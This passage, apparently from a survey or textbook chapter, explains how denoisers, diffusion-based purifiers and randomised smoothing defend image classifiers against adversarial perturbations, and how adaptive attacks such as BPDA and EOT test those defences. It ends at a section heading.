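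Suppose a classifier separates the clusters by sign but gives the wrong answer between 0.6 and 0.9, where there are no clean data. Without the denoiser, an attacker can exploit this flaw by moving a clean input from 1 to 0.9. The denoiser has no information about the flaw, but it sends 0.9 back to almost exactly 1. To make the denoiser output a value between 0.6 and 0.9, the attacker has to supply an input between 0.043 and 0.092. The smallest successful change therefore grows from 0.1 to about 0.91, close to the 1 that would be needed if the classifier had no flaw.

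The denoiser tanh(x̃/σ²) is steepest at the midpoint, where its slope is 1/σ², or 16 for σ = 0.25. In general, the slope of the best denoiser in one dimension is the variance of the clean value given x̃, divided by σ², so it is steep wherever the noisy input leaves real doubt about the clean value.

A good denoiser can thus have a large Lipschitz constant, and some steepness is unavoidable. Any map that sends 0.5 to 1 and −0.5 to −1 has an average slope of 2 between those points, so it cannot be 1-Lipschitz. If the classifier's score is simply x, putting D in front of it raises the global constant from 1 to 16. For a clean input at 1, the radius certified by this constant falls from 1 to 0.06, even though the decision boundary stays at 0 and the input is as far from it as before. The global constant is a poor measure of this defence because the steep part of D lies where there are no data.

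### How denoising resembles smoothing

A denoiser is very smooth near the data. Alain and Bengio showed this for denoising autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild a clean input from a noisy copy through an internal representation. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) points out that an unrestricted autoencoder could learn to copy its input. It would then copy perturbations too.

For small noise ξ, the same kind of expansion as in Bishop's result on noisy training gives

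average of ‖D(x + ξ) − x‖² ≈ average of (‖D(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J‖²),

where J is the Jacobian of D at x and ‖J‖ is its Frobenius norm. Training on slightly noisy inputs therefore has nearly the same effect as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the denoiser's slope, known as a contraction penalty. Bishop's penalty flattens a classifier's output, while this one flattens the map that cleans the input.

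Training trades the penalty off against reconstructing the image, and the balance differs by direction. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation s along some direction, the best denoiser has slope s²/(s² + σ²) there. With σ = 0.1, the slope is 0.99 where s = 1 and 0.2 where s = 0.05. The denoiser therefore preserves changes in directions where natural images vary widely and removes most of any change in other directions. A Lipschitz bound on a classifier applies the same limit in every direction.

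A contractive denoiser can be steep between clusters because Alain and Bengio's penalty weights each location by the amount of data there, so a steep slope in an empty gap adds almost nothing to the loss. They trained a denoiser on points along a two-dimensional spiral and plotted its corrections as arrows. The arrows pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral and reversed direction halfway between arms. These plots show the method at its best, because Alain and Bengio chose two of the most visually appealing results from several training runs. In another run, some corrections away from the spiral did not lead back to it. They note that very small training noise can cause this problem, because the denoiser is then not trained on points far from the data.

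### Early purifiers

Meng and Chen built MagNet from autoencoders trained on clean images. MagNet compares an image with its reconstruction and rejects the image if the difference exceeds a threshold. The defender chooses a threshold that rejects few clean images. MagNet also compares the classifier's probabilities for the image and its reconstruction, which should barely differ if the image is natural. If the image passes, the classifier receives the reconstruction.

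The difference between an image and its reconstruction is an imperfect measure of distance from the data. By the denoiser formula, this difference equals σ² times the gradient of the log-density, which is zero both at a peak of the density and at the bottom of a valley. In the two-cluster example, the denoiser leaves 0 unchanged, so the input furthest from both clusters has no reconstruction error.

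In 2017 Meng and Chen proposed MagNet, a defence that uses autoencoders to reconstruct inputs before they are classified. They reported over 99% accuracy on MNIST against nine of ten attacks when the attacker knew the classifier but not the autoencoders. They also reported that an attacker who knew both could defeat the reconstruction step every time, and proposed choosing at random among several autoencoders. However, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon described an attack that bypassed MagNet with over 99% success.

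PixelDefend, the purifier that Song and colleagues built on PixelCNN, searches for a more probable image near the one it receives. It aims to solve

maximise p(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend,

where x is the received image. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so the method works through the pixels in order. At each one it picks the value that PixelCNN rates most probable, given the values already chosen, among those within ε_defend of the original. A small ε_defend may leave the image outside the training distribution, while a large one can change what the image shows. Song and colleagues chose a value larger than the attack they expected, 16 brightness steps for CIFAR-10, so the method still needs a rough idea of the attacker's budget.

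The PixelDefend paper reported that, at an attack budget of 8 steps, its defence raised an ordinary network's accuracy under the strongest attack tried from 0% to 46%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. With a network trained on one-step attacks, accuracy under attack reached 69%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later cut the 46% to 9% with an attack designed for PixelDefend.

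*Defense-GAN* (2018) replaces the received image with one made by the generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of random numbers into an image. The defence uses gradient descent from several random starts to search for the list whose image is closest to the received one, then passes the generated image to the classifier. This removes any perturbation that the generator cannot produce. It also removes details of the clean image that the generator cannot produce, so a poorly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) points out that an attacker can also use a generative model to make a misleading image from scratch, which leaves no added perturbation to remove.

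All three methods judge success by how close an image is to natural ones or to the received one. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, argued that closeness in pixels is the wrong goal, because a classifier's layers can amplify a small leftover perturbation until it changes the answer. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed how serious this can be in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*. They attacked ImageNet photographs with a one-step method at a budget of 8 brightness steps, which reduced a network's accuracy from 79% to 11%. Deleting a random half of the known perturbation hardly helped, and deleting 80% raised accuracy only to 17%.

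Liao and colleagues therefore trained their denoiser to restore the classifier's internal response. If f_l(x) is the output of layer l for the clean image x, and x̂ is the denoised image, the loss is

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes versions of the guided denoiser that compare the classifier's topmost convolutional layer or its final class scores, and another that uses the classifier's ordinary loss and so needs labels. The guided denoiser won that competition, which was held with the NIPS machine-learning conference. But training it requires access to a classifier's internals, and Niu and colleagues observe that defences of this kind tend to depend on particular classifiers and attacks, so it loses some of the generality that made denoising attractive.

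### Adding noise before removing it

In 2022 Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model as the purifier. A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. It learns a denoiser for every noise level, which gives an estimate of ∇log p at each level.

DiffPure first adds noise to the received image x_a. With pixel values rescaled to between −1 and 1, it forms

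x(t*) = √α·x_a + √(1 − α)·z,

where z is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* grows from 0 to 1. It then runs the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Each step moves the image uphill on the log-density for the current noise level, undoes part of the shrinking by √α, and adds a little fresh noise. The classifier receives the final image.

Running the many steps of the reverse process gives a different result from applying the best denoiser once. In the two-cluster example with σ = 0.25, one application sends 0.1 to 0.92, a weighted average of the clusters that does not occur in the data. An ideal reverse process ends at 1 about 96% of the time and at −1 the other 4%, so its output always looks natural but occasionally belongs to the wrong class.

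Nie and colleagues justify the added noise with a theorem. When clean and attacked images go through the same noising process, their distributions get closer as the noise increases, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With enough noise, the two distributions become almost indistinguishable, so a reverse process that turns noisy clean images back into clean ones should do the same for noisy attacked images.

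The theorem does not give the size of the difference at the t* used in practice. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks. Under the usual noise schedule for such models (β rising linearly from 0.1 to 20), this is equivalent to adding noise of about 43 brightness steps per pixel value, compared with the attacker's 8. But the noise points in a random direction, so its component along the perturbation is typically about 43 steps, while a perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by 8 has a length of about 443. Someone who knew the original photograph and the perturbation could therefore still detect the perturbation easily. Differences between photographs also help to hide it, but the noise alone is not enough, so the reverse process has to remove what remains, which it can do only to the extent that the perturbation does not resemble image content.

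Another theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, when the defence does nothing, so it supports keeping the noise low but does not prove that purification brings the image closer to the original.

The two-cluster example, with a spread of 0.05 in each cluster, shows the tradeoff in choosing how much noise to add. Adding noise of 0.02 and then denoising leaves on average 86% of a small perturbation, because the cluster's own spread could easily account for it. Noise of 0.25 leaves 4% and almost never sends a clean input to the wrong cluster. Noise of 1 removes nearly all of the perturbation but sends a clean input to the wrong cluster about 22% of the time.

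Nie and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell, peaking between 0.075 and 0.15 depending on the type of attack. For a classifier that detects glasses in large portraits, they used t* values of 0.4 and 0.5, presumably because coarse features of a large image survive more noise. A defender who doesn't know the attack can still run DiffPure, but can't be sure of choosing the best t*.

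At t* = 0.1, DiffPure's reported accuracy was 89.02% on clean images and 70.64% against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, measured on 512 test images. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. With one setting for all attacks, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 70.0% against the ℓ∞ attack, 70.9% against ℓ2 changes of length 1 and 55.0% against warping. It varied far less across attacks than the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks cited earlier. These results were reported in 2022, and a stronger attack in *ADBM* (2024) reduced DiffPure's reported robustness from 71.29% to 45.83%.

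In the original tests, when Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell sharply to 39.86%. Randomness might remove more of the perturbation, or it might only make a successful attack harder to find, and this comparison cannot show which.

### Purifiers of 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work tries to ease the trade-off over how much noise to add. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes one approach, which uses the received image to guide the reverse process so that the result stays similar to the input even after heavy noising. But the received image may contain the perturbation, so strong guidance can bring it back.

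*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise in both the forward and the reverse process, and uses a "ring proximity correction" to steer the purified image towards a ring around the original, neither too close nor too far. The upper limit on the distance preserves the content. The lower limit is based on the idea that adversarial examples sit near decision boundaries, so many images very close to them also belong to the wrong class. The method does not use a classifier's predictions as a guide, because an attack that fools the classifier would steer purification towards the wrong class. In their own evaluation, Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two percentage points above the best earlier result they cite.

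*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes sample-specific noise injection, which replaces the shared t* with a value set for each input from the size of the estimated log-density gradient there. A large gradient suggests that the input is improbable and needs more noise, while a clean image can pass with little change. The valley problem from MagNet applies here too, because the gradient vanishes midway between two clusters, where the input is most ambiguous.

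*NAPPure* (2025) argues that standard purifiers solve the special case in which the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image, and that a purifier should account for how the attacker changed it. This extends the defence to other kinds of change, but requires some assumption about the attack.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, purify images by compressing and reconstructing them with a learned lossy model, which discards fine detail and perhaps the perturbation as well. They distinguish distortion, the distance between a reconstruction and its original, from realism, how closely the distribution of reconstructions matches that of natural images. As with the noise in DiffPure, too little distortion keeps the perturbation and too much destroys the content. A realistic model also fills in plausible new detail, such as leaf texture on a tree, whereas a model trained only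 to minimise distortion tends towards an average of the possible details.

In their tests, more realism always helped. With one compression model in front of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy under attack rose from 16.3% in the low-realism setting to 34.5% in the high-realism one. The attacks were tailored to the defence and used a perturbation size of 4/255. These models are deterministic, so randomness cannot explain the difference.

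## Certifying a denoiser by averaging over noise

The purifiers in the last section have been tested empirically, but their robustness has not been proven. It is hard to prove with a Lipschitz bound, because a good denoiser's output changes sharply as its input moves between clusters of natural images.

Randomised smoothing can certify a prediction even when the classifier itself is not smooth. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the majority vote. The vote shares change gradually as the input moves, however steep the classifier is, and a known limit on that change gives a certified radius. The vote is useful only if the classifier recognises the noisy copies. An ordinary classifier can do this if a learned denoiser first removes the noise.

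### Why the vote changes slowly

Let the base classifier f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that f is most likely to give to x + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Lécuyer and co-workers used differential privacy, a theory of how much a noisy output can reveal about its input, to prove the first guarantee that g's label stays the same within some radius of x. Li and co-workers then enlarged that radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the largest radius that can be justified from the vote shares alone, meaning the probabilities that f gives x + ξ each label.

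To see how the proof works, let S be the set of all images that f labels "cat". The noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and the probability p(x) of a "cat" vote is the share of the cloud inside S. An attacker who adds δ to x moves the whole cloud by δ but cannot move S. At a point z, the density of the moved cloud divided by that of the original is

exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

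This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. Therefore, among all sets that hold the same share of the original cloud, the one whose share falls most when the cloud moves consists of all points behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other set swaps some of those points for points further forward, where the moved cloud is relatively denser.

For this worst set, the problem has only one dimension. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t, so that Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The boundary is Φ⁻¹(p(x)) standard deviations ahead of the cloud's centre, and the attack moves the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations towards it. For any S, then,

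Φ⁻¹(p(x + δ)) ≥ Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖/σ.

Swapping x and x + δ gives the matching upper bound. The transformed probability Φ⁻¹(p) is therefore 1/σ-Lipschitz for every class and any base classifier.

The certificate follows as it did from the margin of a Lipschitz network. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class and p_B that of the runner-up. An attack lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount, so the winner cannot change while ‖δ‖ is less than

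R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.33, and R is about 1.16. Doubling the noise would double the radius if the vote shares stayed the same, but more noise usually makes the vote less decisive.

The transform Φ⁻¹ makes the certified radius much larger here. The probability p is itself Lipschitz, with a constant of 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.80 for σ = 0.5. Using that constant directly would certify a radius of only 0.61, because it reflects how fast p can change near 50%, and p changes much more slowly near 0% or 100%.

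No proof that uses only p_A and p_B can certify more than R, because a base classifier with a flat boundary can have exactly these probabilities and a smoothed prediction that changes just beyond R. For a linear two-class classifier, smoothing changes no predictions and R equals the true distance to the boundary. The guarantee covers only perturbations with an ℓ2 norm below R, so a radius of 1.16 on CIFAR-10 does not cover the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows perturbations with a larger ℓ2 norm.

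Resistance to random noise is poor evidence that a classifier resists attacks. Smoothing does not contradict this, because the proof covers only the vote g, and the base classifier f may remain just as fragile. The proof also requires noise far larger than the attack. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, or 24 times the certified radius of 1.16.

### Counting votes

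Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the defender must estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh copies to estimate its probability. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate towards the class it happened to favour. The procedure uses the second count to compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. It sets p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). It abstains if the bound on p_A is not above one half.

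If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, sampling costs little. With σ = 0.5, the radius falls from 1.163 to about 1.145. The loss is greater when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies agree, the best lower bound on p_A at error rate α is α^(1/n), so the largest radius anyone can certify is

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.1%, this ceiling is about 3.8σ, even if f gives every possible image the same label, so that the true radius is infinite. The ceiling is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and only about 4.3σ with a million. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 copies are therefore too few to certify any image at a radius of 1.

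Brau and colleagues count the probabilistic guarantee as one of the two main drawbacks of randomised smoothing, along with its heavy computation. An error rate of 0.1% per image means that up to ten certificates in 10,000 could be false on average. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would lower the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The guarantee depends on the attacker choosing a perturbation before the defender draws the noise.

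Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph but 0.15 seconds to predict its label without a radius, because 100 noisy copies are often enough to identify the most common label. The prediction program abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker may be able to exploit this to prevent any answer, though not to force a wrong one. In the example with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, an attack of length 1.1 is within the certified radius, so it cannot change the winner. In the worst case, though, it reduces the winner's share to about 55%, which 100 copies cannot reliably distinguish from a tie. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

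### Putting a denoiser before the vote

The theorem applies to any base classifier, but one trained only on clean photographs gives poor results. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts each pixel value by 64 of the 255 brightness steps. The noisy copies are so unlike the training photographs that nothing in the classifier's training ensures it will label them correctly. If the votes are spread across classes, the certified radius is small or the program abstains.

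Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the base classifier on noisy images. On ImageNet, their network with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. This approach requires a classifier specially trained to handle noise as well as recognise objects, usually one for each noise level.

Denoised smoothing, which Salman and co-workers introduced in 2020, splits the two tasks. A denoiser D cleans each noisy copy and a pretrained classifier F labels the result, so the base classifier is

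f(x + ξ) = F(D(x + ξ)).

The proof needs no change, because it doesn't depend on how f works internally. Salman and co-workers trained denoisers to restore the pixels, to preserve the classifier's prediction, or both. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that preserving the prediction worked better, which fits Liao and colleagues' argument that closeness in pixels is the wrong goal.

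The example of two clusters at −1 and 1 shows how a denoiser can increase the radius that averaging certifies. The faulty classifier from the last section separates the clusters by sign but errs between 0.6 and 0.9. When it is smoothed with σ = 0.25 and no denoiser, about 29% of the noisy copies of a clean input at 1 land in the faulty range, so p_A is 0.71 and the certified radius is 0.14. With the denoiser tanh(x̃/σ²) in front, only about one copy in 10,000 gets the wrong label, and the radius rises to 0.93 before any allowance for sampling error. The denoiser is as steep as before, but its steepness does not enter the formula for the radius.

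Both certificates are true because the guarantee comes from the averaging. The size of the radius depends on the denoiser, and a bad denoiser can ruin certified accuracy, but it cannot make a certificate false. If the denoiser produces garbage, the votes scatter, and the radius shrinks or the program abstains. If it turns every input into the same picture of a cat, the votes are unanimous and the certificates reach the sampling ceiling. They are still true because the prediction never changes, but on CIFAR-10 the prediction is correct only for the 10% of images that show cats.

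### One step of a diffusion model

Salman and co-workers trained their own denoisers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model instead, with no further training. Such a model expects the noisy images that DiffPure gives it, √α·x + √(1 − α)·z, while smoothing produces x + σz. Multiplying the smoothed image by √α gives the right form when

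σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The defender looks up the time step at which the model's noise schedule reaches this α. The model takes pixel values between −1 and 1 rather than the usual 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. A σ of 0.5 on the usual scale is therefore 1 on the model's scale, so α must be ½.

Carlini and colleagues ran the model only once per noisy copy, instead of running the full reverse process as DiffPure does. One step returns a blurry but mostly faithful estimate of the clean image. The full process produces sharper images that more often belong to the wrong class, because each step adds fresh noise that destroys information about the original. One step is also hundreds of times faster, which matters when a certificate needs up to 100,000 copies. *DiffSmooth* (2023), which combines purification with a further round of local smoothing, reports a proof that the one-step output approximates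 the mean of the images that the full process would generate, and that this mean is close to the original under mild conditions.

The randomness seems to do more harm than the number of steps. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler that ran the diffusion model 35 times per image. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 1, it raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8% and a stronger classifier's from 50.8% to 54.0%. However, using this sampler would make certification many times slower.

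Using a diffusion model for one-step denoising, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 33% for Salman and colleagues' earlier denoisers and 57% for the best specially trained base classifiers. The advantage disappears at large radii. At a radius of 3, which needs heavy noise, the diffusion method certified 13.1%, against 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the model invents content when denoising extremely noisy images.

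Part of the improvement comes from a better classifier. The ImageNet classifier had 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy, and was trained on additional data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 55.7% of images at a radius of 0.5 with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone, and 63.0% with one pretrained on a larger data set. Salman and co-workers had reported 41%. The better denoiser therefore probably accounts for much of the gain, although the classifiers in the two studies also differed.

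Diffusion models are trained on a wide range of noise levels, which helps to explain why they are strong denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained several versions on restricted noise levels and measured how accurately an unmodified classifier recognised the denoised images. A denoiser trained only at σ = 0.5 gave 60.1% accuracy at that level, but 14.5% at σ = 0.25 and 15.4% at σ = 1. Training on the model's full range of noise raised accuracy at σ = 0.5 to 72.3%, so even a defender who needs only one noise level benefits from training on many.

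### What the denoiser leaves behind

A denoised image still differs from a clean one. Let ε be the noise added to an image, in units of σ, and ε̂ the model's estimate of it. Subtracting the estimate leaves

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂),

so the error in the image is σ times the error in the estimated noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues call the resulting mismatch with the classifier's training images a covariate shift, meaning a change in the distribution of its inputs. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ, both in pixels and on a measure of perceived similarity.

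Retraining a diffusion model to preserve the classifier's answers would take a lot of computation, so it is easier to adapt the classifier. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned theirs on images with random noise added and then removed, which raised the certified accuracy of the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 alone from 55.7% to 63.8% at a radius of 0.5. Hedayatnia and colleagues chose the noise adversarially. They started with random noise and altered it by a gradient step, computed through both the denoiser and the classifier, in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. They then added the altered noise to the image, denoised it, and trained the classifier on the result. Certification still uses ordinary random noise, so the theorem applies unchanged.

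In their own comparison on CIFAR-10, with a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues used, the pretrained network certified 45.2% of images at a radius of 0.5. Fine-tuning with random noise raised this to 57.0%, and fine-tuning with adversarial noise raised it to 62.8%. At a radius of 1, the three figures were 23.0%, 42.8% and 46.6%. On ImageNet, they were 62%, 68% and 74% at a radius of 0.5, and 13%, 22% and 29% at a radius of 3.

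The benefit of adapting the classifier to denoised images is clear, but the extra benefit of adversarial noise is less certain. On ImageNet, the rise from 68% to 74% is a net gain of six photographs out of 100. On CIFAR-10, the rise from 57.0% to 62.8% is a net gain of 29 images out of 500.

Training on the worst noise can help certify large radii, even though the certificate depends on how often the classifier errs across random noise, because a large radius leaves room for very few errors. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires about 69% of the votes, whereas a radius of 1.5 requires 99.87%. Results on MNIST fit this explanation. At σ = 0.5, taking two gradient steps instead of one lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 94.6% at a radius of 0.25 but raised it from 87.2% to 90.2% at a radius of 1.5.

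The MNIST results also show that a denoiser is not always worthwhile. SmoothMix uses no denoiser and instead trains the base classifier for smoothing. It certified 98.2% of digits at a radius of 0.5, compared with 94.6% for the best version with a denoiser. For simple images, training a classifier to handle noise may be easier than removing the noise well enough for another classifier to recognise the image.

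### Different noise for different images

The defender has to use the same σ for every image. Low noise keeps the votes accurate but keeps the certified radius small, while high noise allows large radii but makes many images unrecognisable. The best noise level varies between images, so the defender would like to choose σ for each one.

Choosing the σ that gives the largest radius for each image would break the proof, which compares the votes at x and at x + δ under the same noise. If the attack also changes the chosen σ, the program counts votes under different noise at x + δ, and a different class may win. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that σ can vary between inputs as long as it is constant within the radius that the defender wants to certify.

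To ensure this, Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as another classification problem and smooth that too. A small network picks one of a few noise levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, by majority vote over denoised noisy copies of the image. The smoothing theorem gives a radius within which the chosen level cannot change. The ordinary smoothed classifier then uses this level and gives its own radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the chance of a false certificate is at most the sum of the two error rates. Allowing each vote half of the usual 0.1% error rate barely reduces the radius, which in one example falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877. They also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

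They trained the small network to predict which noise level would give each training image the largest certified radius, and then fine-tuned the main classifier at the chosen levels. Their main comparison is with Multiscale, a method by Jeong and Shin that tries several levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the dual method certified 45.3% of images and Multiscale 39.2%. Their ImageNet results, in per cent, also include Carlini and colleagues' method at two fixed noise levels:

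| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing (Sun and colleagues), fine-tuned | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The dual method beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed σ of 0.5, without fine-tuning, does slightly better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1 does better at 2.0. A fixed level is therefore the better choice when the defender knows which radius matters. The dual method is useful when the same system has to certify inputs at both small and large radii. On CIFAR-10 it beat both fixed levels at the largest radii, with 6.7% certified at 2.0 against 4.9% for σ = 1, though again only the dual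 method had fine-tuning.

The small network's choice of noise level must be robust too. If an image lies close to the point where the network would switch levels, the final radius is small even if the main vote is unanimous. Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to give consistent answers under noise, although it then picked the best level less often.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, keep the total noise fixed and adapt how the denoiser uses the image. Smoothing normally gives the denoiser one noisy view of x. Several views with more noise can carry the same amount of information. Views with noise levels σ₁, σ₂, … are together equivalent to one view with noise σ, where

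1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Four views with noise of 2 thus reveal as much about x as one view with noise of 1. The method starts from pure noise and runs a diffusion model backwards, blending a little of the real image into the model's prediction at each step before adding noise again. Each step is a noisy view, and it can depend on what the earlier ones revealed. A privacy filter, another tool from differential privacy, tracks the sum on the right and stops the blending before that sum exceeds 1/σ². The process therefore reveals no more about x than a single view with noise σ, so the usual formula for the radius still holds.

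The measured gains are small. On 250 ImageNet photographs, the one-step method did best at σ = 1, with 62.0% against 60.4% for the adaptive method with five votes per noise sample. At σ = 1.5, the adaptive method reached 46.8% and the one-step method 38.4%. But DensePure, which runs the full reverse process several times and takes a vote, reached 45.6% without any adaptation, only three photographs fewer than the adaptive method. These are certified accuracies at a radius of zero, where a certificate shows only that the correct class wins the vote by a statistically clear majority. Shpilevskiy and colleagues did not report certified accuracy at any positive radius.

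## Whether denoising survives an attacker who knows about it

An attacker with copies of the denoiser D and the classifier F can treat F(D(x)) as a single network and search for a perturbation that still makes F misclassify the input after denoising. How robust a denoiser appears depends heavily on how well its evaluators carry out that search.

### The first direct test

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, ran this test on MNIST about a year after Szegedy and colleagues described the problem. They attacked four small networks with Szegedy and colleagues' method, adjusted so that at least 99% of attacked images fooled each network, and recorded the average distortion per pixel this required. They then trained an autoencoder to restore attacked images to the originals and leave clean images unchanged.

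The autoencoder cut each network's error on attacked images from about 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7% when the perturbations were made for the classifier alone. The error was at most 9.2% for attacks on networks that the autoencoder had not seen in training. Even a denoiser trained only on Gaussian noise reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together. The combination failed at smaller distortions than the classifier on its own:

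| Network | Classifier alone | With autoencoder | With smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

An ideal denoiser made the smallest successful change about nine times larger in the two-cluster example, but the trained one here made it roughly half as large. The ideal denoiser gives the best answer for every input. A trained network is reliable only on inputs like those in its training set, and the new attack can use inputs unlike those. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had extra blind spots because it had learned nothing about the classification task.

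They concluded that the whole network should be trained to be flat around the data, and added a smoothness penalty to the classifier. The penalty raised the distortion an attack needed by 8% to 27%, while clean error rose by at most half a percentage point. Adding Gaussian noise to every layer during training was simpler and achieved most of that gain. For the network with layers of 200 units, the distortion needed was 0.099 with noise and 0.102 with the penalty.

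The penalty did not guarantee robustness. Gu and Rigazio wanted to penalise the slope of the network's output with respect to its input, but that took too much computation, so they penalised the slope of each layer separately. They acknowledged that this need not minimise the penalty they wanted and that it limits what the network can learn. Like the other gradient penalties, it acts only at the training points. The distortions in the table come from one attack method, and a better attack might need less distortion. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that researchers have since introduced many stronger attacks.

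### When gradients mislead the attacker

Most attacks follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. If a defence removes, distorts or randomises that gradient, the attack can fail even though a successful perturbation exists within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and developed attacks that get around it.

The two-cluster denoiser tanh(x̃/σ²), with σ = 0.25, shows how a gradient can vanish. At a clean input of 1, its slope is about 10⁻¹², which a program using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Suppose the classifier uses the sign of the denoised value and the attack budget is 1.5. An attack that starts at the clean input and follows the computed gradient never moves, so the evaluator records perfect robustness, even though lowering the input by slightly more than 1 flips the answer.

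Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with this by running the real denoiser forwards but replacing it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity, which returns its input unchanged. In the example, the attack then moves steadily left and crosses zero. For random defences, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs. Both methods only approximate the gradient. The identity is a poor approximation of a denoiser that changes its input a lot, and an average over a few runs can still be noisy.

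A penalty on the gradient of the loss can produce misleading results in the same way, because a network can reduce the penalty by scaling up its scores. Multiplying every score in the earlier example by 1,000 makes the runner-up's probability too small for a 32-bit number, so the computed gradient of the loss is zero although the boundary has not moved. An attack that uses the gap between the two scores instead of the loss avoids this problem.

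### DiffPure under better attacks

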